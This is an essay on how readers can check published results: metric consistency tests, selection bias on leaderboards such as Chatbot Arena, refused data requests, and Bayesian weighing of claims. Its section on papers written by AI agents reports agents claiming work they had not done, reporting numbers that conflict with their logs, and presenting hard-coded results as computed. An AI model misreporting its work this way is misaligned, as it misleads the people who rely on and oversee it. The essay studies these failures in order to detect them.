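The first two figures mean that the filter was right about 90 of the 100 dangerous requests and 170 of the 200 harmless ones. That makes 260 out of 300, an accuracy of about 0.867, so the reported 0.91 cannot be right. Rounding can't explain the difference. Depending on how the lab rounded, a specificity of 0.85 could stand for 169, 170 or 171 correct out of 200, all of which give an accuracy between 0.863 and 0.870.

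In this case a reader can check the accuracy without knowing the number of requests. With *p* positives and *n* negatives, accuracy equals (*p* × sensitivity + *n* × specificity)/(*p* + *n*). This is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it cannot exceed both. A reported accuracy of 0.89 would pass this test, and a reader would need the actual counts, 100 and 200, to rule it out.

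Kovács and Fazekas (2023) presented *mlscorecheck*, a free software package that automates such tests for 20 common scores. The user enters the reported scores, the precision to which the paper gives them, and a description of the experiment, including the numbers of positives and negatives. For a single test set, the package looks for numbers of correctly classified positives and negatives that together produce every reported score, within rounding. The filter example has 101 × 201 = 20,301 such pairs, few enough for a computer to try them all. For larger sets, the package tries the possible values of one number and solves for the other.

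The tests can be very sensitive when a paper gives enough decimal places. In one example, a program correctly classifies 81 of 100 positives and 850 of 1,000 negatives, which gives an accuracy of 0.8464. If a paper printed 0.8474 instead, the package would report an inconsistency, because no whole number of correct answers out of 1,100 rounds to that figure.

Averages are harder to check. Researchers with little data often use cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, five parts, test on each part after training on the other four, and average the five scores. Each part has its own unknown counts, so even with only about ten positives and ten negatives per part, there are roughly ten billion combinations. For these cases, Fazekas and Kovács used integer linear programming. They write each reported average as limits on a sum of whole-number counts, and a standard solver either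 finds counts that satisfy all the limits or shows that none exist. This works for only four scores, among them accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. If a paper doesn't describe the split, the package can try every possible one, provided the dataset is small.

Fazekas and Kovács stress that their tests are not statistical and therefore have no false-positive rate. If a test finds an inconsistency, the reported scores could not have come from the experiment as the user described it. The user usually takes that description from the paper, which may itself describe the experiment wrongly. The test can't show whether the mistake is in the scores or in the account of the method, or whether it was intentional.

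### Published papers that failed

Fazekas and Kovács applied their tests to several areas of medical machine learning. The most informative case was predicting premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus. The public dataset has only 38 positive and 262 negative records, yet several papers reported nearly perfect predictions. An earlier team had rebuilt the methods of 11 such papers and concluded that the researchers had probably all made the mistake of creating artificial positive records, similar to the real ones, before splitting the data into training and test sets. This would have put near-copies of test records in the training data.

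Fazekas and Kovács checked one of these papers, which reported an average accuracy of 0.9447 from five-part cross-validation, along with a sensitivity and a specificity. They tried all 918 ways of splitting the 300 original records, and none could produce the three scores. GRIM would have been enough, because with five equal parts of 60 the average accuracy must be a count out of 300, and 283 correct gives 0.9433 while 284 gives 0.9467. When they assumed that the test data included artificial records, bringing the positives to 244, they found a split that worked. The suspected mistake could therefore explain the scores, but this is weaker evidence that the mistake was made, because the assumption allowed 2.6 million splits and only one had to fit.

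Fazekas and Kovács applied the tests to scores from 100 papers on programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The useful part of each photograph is a disc, and the dark area around it makes up about 30% of the pixels. Those pixels are easy to classify, so counting them raises the accuracy, but most researchers had not reported whether they counted them. About 30% of the scores fitted neither way of counting, and each of the others fitted exactly one. Most of the papers had ranked methods by comparing scores computed in different ways.

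Fazekas and Kovács also looked at ten highly cited papers on classifying skin lesions, seven of which gave enough detail to test. Two passed, three had a few inconsistent sets of scores that might be typing errors, and two had more serious problems. One of those last two described an unusual weighting that explained its scores. Fazekas and Kovács found no interpretation that made sense of the other paper's scores.

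Such errors also occur outside medicine. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, checked 2,456 results from 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. They found inconsistencies in 262 results (11%) from 16 papers and could not check another 715 (29%) because the papers gave too little information. Fazekas and Kovács point out that the older tool used in this study does not account for averaging across parts of the data and can flag correct results as inconsistent, so the 11% may be somewhat too high. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, examined 101 later papers in the same field and judged that almost half still gave too little detail for an easy reproduction.

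Language models can now do much of the work of finding the numbers in a paper, which used to take longer than checking them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system in which two models from different developers each list the numerical statements in a paper and quote the passage containing each number. To guard against misread or invented numbers, another model sees only the quoted passage and identifies the number in it. Ordinary code then does the arithmetic for eleven kinds of check, such as whether the entries in a table row add up to the printed total.

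### The best of several variants

None of these checks can detect whether a paper picked its best score and left out the rest, because the highest of ten scores is still a score that a model got. But readers can calculate how much this selection might have inflated the reported score.

Suppose a model's true score is 70%, meaning it would get 70% of an endless supply of similar questions right. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2.05 points, so the model has about an 18% chance of scoring 72% or more by luck. Now suppose the lab tests ten equally good variants whose scores are independent. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 3 points, above the true value.

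| Variants tested, each with a true score of 70% | Expected best score | Chance that the best reaches 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 18% |
| 2 | 71.2% | 32% |
| 5 | 72.4% | 62% |
| 10 | 73.2% | 86% |
| 27 | 74.1% | over 99% |

Assuming independent scores overstates the inflation from picking the best one on a fixed test. Variants of one model answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so at a correlation of 0.9 the best of ten is only about 1 point too high. Variants also differ in quality, which makes the highest scorer more likely to be a better model and is a legitimate reason to test several. But a reader who sees only the highest score can't tell how much of it is due to quality and how much to luck.

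### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The number 27 in the table comes from a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. LMArena, which runs the site, converts the votes into a rating for each model and publishes a leaderboard that companies often quote.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many unreleased model variants under anonymous names and publish only the best rating. Using head-to-head model comparisons they had collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic labs. The researchers acknowledged that several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

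"The Leaderboard Illusion" uses a simulation to estimate how much Meta could have gained by testing private variants, because the ratings of those variants were not available. One passage puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants, but another puts it at about 50 points for twenty. Testing more variants can't reduce the expected maximum, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

Their experiment on the live site is better evidence. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

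LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It said that any developer could test private variants, within the site's capacity, and that LMArena had published this policy in March 2024. It also argued that the difference between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlapped, and that the simulated gain depended on an assumption about how much variants differ that was not based on Arena data. A companion note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulation did not separate choosing a variant that is truly better, which is what a benchmark is for, from choosing one that got lucky. In LMArena's own simulation, the top-scoring of 50 identical models was rated about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, and the bias faded as new votes came in. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena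 also planned to label the released model's rating "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

The overlapping margins don't really answer the criticism, because a company that submits the same model twice and publishes only the higher rating is exploiting this noise. The two sides are closer on the size of the effect than they seem. The identical copies had margins of about ±21 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good models would be rated about 22 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points for the best of 50 implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible for models with more votes. How much selection inflates a rating therefore depends heavily on how many votes the variants had when the company chose between them.

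LMArena's best argument, that new votes correct the winner's rating, does not apply to a fixed test like the 500 questions. The lab runs the test, picks the winner and publishes its score, and no new questions are added to bring the score back down.

### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

A reader who suspects hidden selection usually doesn't know how many variants the lab tested. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculated how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead unconvincing.

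Their method starts from the worst case in which the lab has no real advantage, where every hidden variant is exactly as good as the rival. It then asks how often the best of *k* such variants would lead the rival by at least the published margin. The largest *k* for which this happens no more than 5% of the time is the number of variants that the lead can survive. If the scores follow a normal distribution and each is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the best variant leads by more than *m* is

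P(lead > *m*) = E[1 − Φ((*m* − *G*)/√(1 − ρ_w))^*k*]

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and the power *k* applies to that probability. The scores of two variants have correlation ρ_w, and the scores of a variant and the rival have correlation ρ_b. *G* is the luck that all the variants share when compared with the rival, and it is a normal variable with variance 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b. Once *G* is fixed, the rest of each variant's luck is independent of the others', so the *k*th power gives the chance that all of them stay below *m*. E is the average over the possible values of *G*.

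The four-point lead in the earlier example, 72% against 68% with 70 disagreements, was 2.4 standard errors. It remains statistically significant with up to six hidden variants, whatever the correlation between them. That limit rises to eight if the variants resemble one another only as much as they resemble the rival, and to at least 27 if their scores have a correlation of 0.9. The calculation requires the disagreement counts as well as the two published scores, because it starts from the number of standard errors.

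Yang and Chen applied the method to an archived version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 395 models and 28,659 questions. They tested 394 leads, each of one model over a close competitor from another developer. Chance could explain 391 of them, even without allowing for hidden variants. This reflects the crowded leaderboard more than hidden selection, because neighbours among 395 models are bound to have similar scores. The top model led by 2.6 standard errors. In their simplest calculation, this lead held up with 13 hidden variants at a correlation of 0.42, 17 at 0.56 and 30 at 0.71. On a later version of the leaderboard, the fourth-ranked model had a lead of 3.0 standard errors, which held up with 27 hidden variants under every adjustment they applied.

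The weak point is the correlation, which outsiders can't observe and which is hard to define. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model and measured how similarly they did on MMLU and GSM8K, a much shorter mathematics test. Pooling all the questions gave a correlation of about 0.9. The leaderboard ranks models by the equally weighted average of the two test scores, and for that average the correlation was only 0.46, because most of the random variation comes from the shorter test. That figure rose to 0.92 when they also treated MMLU's choice of subjects as random. Because the correlation depends on how it is calculated, they report a curve showing the number of variants at each correlation.

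A lead that fails the test may still be real, and failing is not evidence that the lab tested hidden variants. The method also assumes that the lab fixed its set of variants before seeing any scores. A lab that keeps adjusting its model in response to benchmark results can inflate its scores in ways the calculation doesn't cover.

### Wrong numbers that pass

These checks can show that published figures are wrong or poorly supported, but they can't confirm that the figures are right, because a mistake that affects every figure in the same way leaves them consistent. If the evaluation harness marked 20 wrong answers as correct, for example, the score and everything computed from it would still agree.

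Copying errors can also go unnoticed, because the wrong number often looks as reasonable as the right one. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) used an AI tool to help regenerate the tables in software-engineering papers from the released code and data. It found 20 mismatches in 13 papers, 57% of those studied. All 13 had received a conference badge certifying that their materials were reusable. Five of the mismatches were errors in copying data by hand, and finding them required the underlying records.

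Papers written by AI agents can also attach a real number from the experiment to the wrong claim. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that checking whether the number appears somewhere in the agent's output will miss such errors. To catch one, a checker has to trace the number back to the run that produced it.

Invented numbers are sometimes easier to spot. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) compared tables that AI had fabricated with tables from human-written papers, and found that the differences and percentage changes in the fabricated tables were less likely to match the other values. But this check only catches careless invention, because someone who makes up the 500 grades first and then calculates every figure from them will produce consistent results.

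## What it shows when data are missing or refused

If someone invents a consistent set of figures, the only way to detect it is to check the underlying records, and authors usually decide who sees those. Journal editors have more power than most readers because they can ask for the records before agreeing to publish. Two editors have reported the results of doing so.

### Two editors who asked

Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain*, handled 180 manuscripts between early 2017 and September 2019. For 41 of them, he asked for the raw data before he would send the manuscript to reviewers. His paper *No raw data, no science* (2020) reports that 21 of the 41 were withdrawn without any data being sent. The other 20 were resubmitted, and he rejected 19 of them because the data were insufficient. Nine had data for only part of the results or none at all, seven had data that did not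 match the results, and two contained duplicated or spliced images. The one remaining manuscript went to reviewers, and the journal published it.

Miyakawa picked these manuscripts because their results looked "too beautiful to be true", with very large effects or suspiciously little variation between samples. The failure rate of 40 out of 41 therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary papers. It also doesn't measure how many of the suspicious results were false, because his request included exact p-values and corrections where the authors had run many tests, and authors who found this too much trouble could go to another journal.

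At least 14 of the 40 manuscripts were published elsewhere, 12 of them in journals that required or recommended sharing data with readers on request. Miyakawa asked the 12 research teams for their data. Ten did not answer, one sent data for a single sample per condition instead of six, and one declined because the data contained other new findings. Miyakawa suspects that some of the data never existed. His estimate that 26 of the 40 manuscripts involved fabrication deserves little weight because it is based on researchers' guesses in a Twitter poll.

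John Carlisle, an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, checked all 526 randomised trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020 (Carlisle, 2020, *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*). He could measure how much the data add because he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient for 153 of the trials, and only the manuscript and other documents for the other 373.

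| | With patient records | Without patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Trials examined | 153 | 373 |
| Carlisle found false data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Carlisle judged the trial fatally flawed | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

"False data" here covers copied rows, impossible values, wrong calculations and material duplicated from other papers, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

The table overstates what the spreadsheets revealed, because Carlisle did not request them at random. Until March 2019 he asked for them mainly when a trial had already raised suspicion, and he obtained them for 16 of 314 trials. The journal then began requesting them routinely for trials from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts, and he obtained them for 137 of 212. It is fairer to compare all the trials submitted in each period, with or without a spreadsheet. The share in which he found false data rose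 from 4% to 29%. If the trials in the two periods were equally sound, Carlisle missed more than six in seven of those with false data in the first period.

The false data were hard to detect from the published summaries. Carlisle was known for a statistical test that checks whether a trial's patient groups are as similar at the start as random allocation would make them. At the threshold the *New England Journal of Medicine* had used, this test did not flag 61 of the 73 trials with false data. He had edited another trial through five revisions, and his journal had published it, before he asked for the spreadsheet. When he sorted its 536 rows by age, height and weight, he found blocks of copied data.

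Ioannidis (2020), in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, pointed out that no second person had checked Carlisle's judgments. He also thought Carlisle had probably undercounted, because a spreadsheet exposes clumsy copying but not skilful fabrication. Ioannidis estimated that there were 200,000 to 300,000 false trials by multiplying the rates for seven countries by the number of trials registered there and allowing for unregistered trials. That estimate is much less reliable than the rise from 4% to 29%. The rate for Egypt, for example, came from seven trials and the rate for Iran from four, all sent to one specialist journal.

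### Promises to share on request

Most readers can only write to the authors and ask for the data. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* tested whether this works. In a random sample of 157 research articles published between 2009 and 2015, 50 described their raw data as available in some way. The paper's authors emailed 38 of the researchers who wrote them. Sixteen replied, and six sent data.

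A policy that only requires authors to state whether they will share their data may change very little. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared 65 trials published before medical editors adopted such a policy with 65 published afterwards. The number with a data-sharing statement rose from none to 11. Five of the 11 offered the data on request, but none of those five teams responded to emails asking for it. The researchers obtained data for two trials from before the policy and two from after it.

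Researchers sometimes refuse to share data even when a journal requires it. In *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, Savage and Vickers (2009) asked ten authors for data that their journals explicitly required them to share. Four refused, and a reminder of the rule did not change their minds.

These samples are small, but many papers make the same offer. *Data Availability Statements of Publications in Journals*, a 2026 survey of 998 dentistry papers, found that 40.4% offered data "on reasonable request", while 3.0% named a repository and linked to the data. A reader shouldn't count such an offer as evidence that anyone can check the result.

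### AI papers with and without their code

AI researchers seldom need to protect patients' privacy, and they can often rerun an experiment from files. Several groups have therefore tried to reproduce large numbers of AI papers and recorded how success varied with what the authors had released.

In 2019, Edward Raff reported on several years of trying to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers by writing new code for their methods, without using the authors' code. Raff succeeded with 162 of them (63.5%). According to Gundersen and colleagues, that rate rose to 84% after Raff contacted authors. So many of the failures probably came from details missing in the papers rather than from false results.

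Gundersen and colleagues chose the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and allowed up to 40 hours of work on each. They counted a paper as at least partly reproduced if one or more of its experiments led to the original conclusion.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a similar task. The researchers selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and chose in advance one result from each paper that an agent had to reproduce within a set tolerance. Four agents tried each paper once, and a separate language model graded each attempt from the agent's logs and outputs rather than the agent's own report. The table gives the best agent's result in each group.

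| Study | What the authors had released, or the team used | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Raff | Paper, without the authors' code | 162 of 255 (64%) |
| Gundersen and colleagues | Code and data | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Gundersen and colleagues | Data only | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Code, data and trained weights | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Code and data | 9 of 33 (27%) |
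| Salunkhe and colleagues | Data only | 5 of 33 (15%) |

Within each study that compared levels of release, papers that released more material had a higher success rate. Gundersen and colleagues found that 86% of papers with code and data succeeded, against 33% of those with data only. They tested only 22 papers, so the gap could be luck, as chance alone would produce one that large about 6% of the time. The gap is more convincing if partial successes don't count. Five of the seven papers with code and data then succeeded, against one of the 15 with data only, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

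Reproduction rates also differ greatly between studies. Without the authors' code, Raff reproduced 64% of papers, Gundersen and colleagues 33%, and the best AI agent 15%. Much of that spread must come from who was trying, how long they had and what counted as success. A failed reproduction is therefore weak evidence against a paper unless a competent team made a serious attempt. Gundersen and colleagues failed to reproduce ten data-only papers, but five of those attempts produced no result that could contradict the paper. The agents in RECLAIM often stopped early, using on average 29% of their computing allowance when they failed. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and had no human attempts for comparison.

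These rates leave out papers that nobody could test. Gundersen and colleagues never started on eight of their 30 papers because they would have had to collect new data or use special hardware. Their overall success rate is 50% of the papers they attempted but 37% of all 30. Salunkhe and colleagues kept papers without published weights or code. Of the papers they had classified, they removed about 5% because other material an agent would need was inaccessible, and they later dropped papers that depended on paid commercial models. The dropped papers may be as sound as the rest, but results about commercial models, which many readers care about most, are among the most likely to be missing.

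### Papers written by AI agents

The files behind a paper can also reveal mistakes that no reader would suspect. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested nine AI agents on 15 unpublished follow-up studies. These came from scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, and built on the scientists' own papers. Each agent attempted all 15, producing 135 papers in total, with code and logs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged every paper against conditions agreed with the scientists. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check.

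The most common defect, found in 90 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 85 papers, reported numbers conflicted with the records, and 68 papers included claims of work that the agent had not done. Only two papers presented a result written directly into the code as if the agent had computed it.

A paper failed if it broke even one condition. *Beyond fabrication*, an outside re-analysis of the released files, gives examples of the judge's reasons. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repeats when the agent had run nine.

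The total also depends on the judge. GPT-6 Astra, the original judge, was also one of the nine competitors, and its own papers passed 11 times out of 15, more than any other agent's. *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. Claude ranked the groups of developers in the same order, which is some evidence that GPT-6 Astra did not just favour its own work. But Claude passed 12 of the 30 papers, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six.

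Two people then traced a sample of numbers from the papers back to the agents' files and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 were in the files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment, or a single run when the paper reported an average. The other six were missing from the files, though an agent might have calculated them without saving them. A wrong number is therefore more often misplaced than invented. An automatic checker that looked for each number's source left many unconfirmed, but people could trace most of the unconfirmed ones they examined, so a number with no visible source is often correct.

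The 114 failures came to light because Lee and colleagues required every agent to hand over its code and logs. The failures show that a paper can look finished while its own files contradict it, but they are not an estimate of how often this happens in papers by people or in companies' reports on their own models.

### Separating openness from care

The difference between open and closed papers in these studies has at least two possible causes. Released code and data help outsiders repeat the work and find mistakes in it. But careful groups may also be more willing to share, and their results would have held up even if they had released nothing. Neither Gundersen and colleagues nor RECLAIM could separate the two causes, because in both cases the original authors had decided what to release.

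*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested how well a language model could detect four kinds of flaw in research by AI systems, including choosing which results to report after seeing the test scores. With only the final paper, the model's verdicts were right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. With the logs and code as well, they were right 74% of the time. The research was the same in both cases, so the authors' carefulness cannot explain the difference.

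Carlisle's comparison before and after the policy change is similar but less controlled, because the trials were different. Both studies support the claim that records help examiners find faults, but neither tests whether a group does better work when it knows others will see its records.

### Does a refusal mean a weak result?

Someone who concludes that a result is weak because the researchers won't share their data is assuming that the researchers have the data, know the data would look bad, and would have shared better data.

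Authors don't always have the data. *Willingness to Share Research Data* (Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, 2011) examined 49 psychology papers whose authors had all signed an agreement to share. For 28 of the papers, the authors sent nothing. In 13 cases they never replied, and in 12 they promised to send the data later but had not done so six years on. In the other three, they had lost the data or had no time to prepare them. Likewise, an AI developer that credits a new component with an improvement may never have run the comparison needed to support the claim, in which case it has no unfavourable result to hide.

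Authors may also not know what is wrong with their paper. Someone who has copied a number from the wrong run believes it is right. In one of the trials Carlisle examined, the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. Carlisle also describes two COVID-19 papers that relied on patient records from the company Surgisphere. The papers were retracted because all but one of the authors had no access to the records, and those authors could not have judged whether the data were good.

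Authors withhold data so often that withholding does little to separate weak results from strong ones. Most of the BMJ authors who had described their data as available never sent them, and it would be strange if all their results were weak. This counts against the last assumption, that authors with good data would have shared them.

To test whether reporting errors were more common when data were not shared, Wicherts and colleagues recalculated 1,148 p-values in the 49 papers from other printed statistics, which did not require the raw data. They found 49 inconsistencies, 36 of them in papers whose authors had not shared their data. In seven papers, all with unshared data, an error made a result look statistically significant when it was not. Results in the papers with unshared data also tended to lie closer to the usual threshold for significance.

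Later work has not confirmed the link. In three larger studies in 2017, Nuijten and colleagues found no convincing connection between available data and fewer such errors, though they looked at openly published data and journal policies instead of personal requests. Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues studied personal requests in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* (2023). They reproduced the original result from the original data, tried reasonable variations of the analysis, then repeated the test on a larger set of papers from 2012. They found no robust evidence that authors who refuse to share data make more errors.

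All these studies could count only errors visible in the published papers, and Carlisle's results suggest that those are a small part of the total. Refusal to share data could be unrelated to misprinted p-values and still be related to problems in the data themselves. For now, a refusal on its own is weak evidence that a result is wrong.

### The unravelling argument

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version of the theoretical argument that when sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it, their silence should reveal bad news. The same argument can be applied to AI labs.

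Suppose each lab has a score from 0 to 100 for how well its raw data support its main finding, and labs are spread evenly over this range. Readers see a lab's score if it publishes its data, and otherwise assume it is average among the labs that haven't published. When no lab has published, readers put each one at 50, so any lab above 50 gains by publishing. Once those labs have published, the rest average 25, so labs above 25 gain by publishing too. This continues until every lab but the worst has published, so readers can infer that a lab withholding its data has bad data.

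The argument holds only if publishing is a small burden. Suppose it is as bad for a lab as losing 10 points of readers' trust. Every lab below 20 then stays silent. A lab at exactly 20 does equally well either way, because publishing leaves it with 10 points and the average for silent labs between 0 and 20 is also 10. In this example the cut-off is always twice the burden, so a burden of 50 would keep every lab silent and readers would learn nothing.

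Readers must also know that the lab has the data. Suppose publishing is free, but readers believe that one lab in four has no records to publish, however good its result. Labs whose results rate below about 33 can then stay silent, because readers can't tell them from labs without records. Readers will rate a silent lab at about 33, well below the average of 50 but far above the lowest rating.

Whether these conditions hold for an AI lab depends on which records are missing. A lab that reports 72% on a test of 500 questions must have had 500 grades when it calculated the score. It could publish a list of those grades with almost no effort and without revealing the questions or the model's answers. Both conditions nearly hold in this case, so a lab that refuses a direct request for the grades gives readers some reason for suspicion.

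Withholding the questions or the transcripts is weaker evidence of bad results. Publishing the questions can spoil the test for later models, and transcripts may help competitors copy the model, so even a lab with excellent results has reasons to withhold them. For discarded runs and untested comparisons, readers often don't know whether any records exist. Inferring bad results from silence also assumes that a lab with good news can prove it, but a lab that tested only one variant would find it hard to prove that there were no others.

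The argument that silence suggests bad data also requires readers to trust a lab less when it withholds data. If customers and journalists repeat a headline score whether or not the item-level grades come with it, a lab gains little by publishing them. Labs routinely announce scores without these grades, and if the argument fully applied to them, only those with the worst data would do so. A lab's silence is more informative when it differs from the lab's usual practice. If a lab publishes the grades for nine tests and withholds them for a tenth, readers know that it keeps such records and is able to release them, so they have more reason to ask what is different about the tenth.

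## Weighing plausibility against verifiability

When a lab doesn't release its raw data, readers can usually infer little from that, so they need other ways to judge its findings. They can estimate how likely a claim seemed before the lab reported it (its prior plausibility) and how often a lab would report such a claim if it were false. Bayes' rule combines the two estimates.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a probability of 80% has odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, in its favour. The calculation is then

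odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a report is if its claim is true than if the claim is false. Suppose a lab would report a result 90% of the time if the result were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The false reports could come from bugs, lucky runs, selective reporting or, occasionally, fabrication. The likelihood ratio is then 90/10, or 9.

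Now suppose the lab makes two claims. The first is that its new model writes slightly better code than the last one, which readers already thought 80% likely. The lab's report multiplies the odds by nine, from 4:1 to 36:1, which raises the probability to about 97%. The second is that a one-line change has halved the cost of training, which readers thought 5% likely. The same ninefold increase raises those odds from 1:19 to 9:19, or about 32%, so the second claim is still probably false.

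An audit adds a second likelihood ratio. If an auditor passes every true report and catches nine in ten false ones, a true report is ten times as likely to pass as a false one. A pass therefore raises the odds of the first claim to 360 to 1 and those of the second to 90 to 19, a probability of about 83%. The table shows the same calculation as counts.

| Out of 100 claims of each kind | Prior of 80% | Prior of 5% |
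|---|---|---|
| True claims, false claims | 80, 20 | 5, 95 |
| True reports, false reports | 72, 2 | 4.5, 9.5 |
| Share of reports that are true | 97% | 32% |
| True and false reports that pass an audit | 72, 0.2 | 4.5, 0.95 |
| Share of passed reports that are true | 99.7% | 83% |

The lab is equally reliable in both columns, but most of its surprising reports are false because 95 of the 100 surprising claims it tested were false. On average, it wrongly reports a tenth of those 95 as true, which gives 9.5 false reports, compared with 4.5 correct reports from the five true claims.

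Nobody has measured the 90% and 10% for AI labs, and the 10% is probably higher for plausible claims, because someone who invents a result has reason to make it believable, and an honest researcher who gets the expected answer has less reason to look for a bug. If labs reported 40% of false but plausible claims, the first column would contain eight false reports instead of two, and readers should be 90% sure of a report in that column instead of 97%.

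### Which claims an audit helps with

Passing the audit raises belief in the surprising claim by about 51 percentage points and in the plausible one by less than three. This auditor passes every true report, so a report that fails must be false. Failing therefore lowers belief in the plausible claim more, from 97% to zero. But only about 2% of plausible reports fail, compared with 61% of surprising ones. Averaged over both outcomes, an audit shifts belief by about 39 points for the surprising claim and 5 for the plausible one.

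The shift is largest for claims that the bare report raises to 50%, here those with a prior of 10%. It shrinks again for claims that seem nearly impossible. A claim with a prior of one in a thousand rises to about 1% after the bare report and 8% after the audit, so it needs much stronger evidence, such as a proof that anyone can check.

Auditors with little time will therefore find more errors if they pick surprising claims, as Miyakawa did when he asked for the data behind results that looked too good. But if they audit all 14 surprising reports in the table and none of the 74 plausible ones, they will miss about one false surprising report and both false plausible ones. Two thirds of the remaining errors will then be in claims that readers believe with 97% confidence and are likely to build on.

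### A paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had given its 1,018 scientists, in random order, an AI tool for discovering materials. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, though most became less satisfied with their work. The preprint did not name the company, and the data were not public.

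Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, championed the paper, according to The Wall Street Journal's *MIT Says It No Longer Stands Behind Student's AI Research Paper*. Futurism reports that Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel prize, called it "fantastic". The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

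TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits* reports that in January 2025 a computer scientist who knew materials science took concerns about the paper to Acemoglu and Autor. They alerted MIT, which began a confidential review in early February. In May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the preprint to be withdrawn and said the preprint's author was no longer at the university.

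This is roughly what the calculation predicts for a plausible claim. By 2024 several experiments had found that AI helped writers, programmers and customer-service staff work faster, so a similar result for scientists was easy to believe. The person who raised concerns knew the scientists' field. An economist can judge whether the statistics are sensible, but a materials specialist can better judge whether a company could have discovered and counted materials as described.

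This case doesn't fit perfectly. Earlier in 2024, Acemoglu had forecast that AI would raise the economy's overall productivity by less than 1% in ten years, so a 44% gain should have surprised him more than most people. One case also can't show that plausible errors escape detection more often than others, because undetected errors never appear on a list of known cases.

Outsiders can't check MIT's verdict on the paper either. MIT cited student privacy law and has not explained what its review found, so outsiders don't know whether someone invented the data, altered them or described them wrongly. The verdict is still strong evidence against the paper, because disowning a celebrated paper embarrasses a university, and a university would very rarely do so if the paper were sound.

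### Google's chip-placement paper

Opinion on Toner-Rodgers's paper reversed within six months. Experts have argued for five years about a 2021 *Nature* paper from Google and still disagree.

The paper is about placing macros, the large components of a computer chip, such as blocks of memory. Engineers position these before adding millions of smaller components and wiring everything together, and a poor layout makes the chip slower or more power-hungry. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score by trial and error, to place the macros one at a time. They reported that in under six hours their method, later named AlphaChip, produced layouts at least as good as those of human engineers. They tested it on five blocks of Google's own AI chips, whose designs are secret.

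Markov (2023), a chip-design researcher, objected in *The False Dawn* that Google's paper withheld most of the inputs and some critical steps. He relied on two evaluations that had found the paper's method worse than older ones. Google researchers wrote the first, which Google declined to publish. In 2022 Google dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee, the engineer behind that evaluation, and he sued. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, wrote the second. They rebuilt the method from the paper and Google's partial code, ran it on public chip designs, and found that it did not beat existing techniques. Kahng had earlier praised the paper in a *Nature* commentary, but he retracted the commentary in September 2023 because new information about the methods had changed his assessment.

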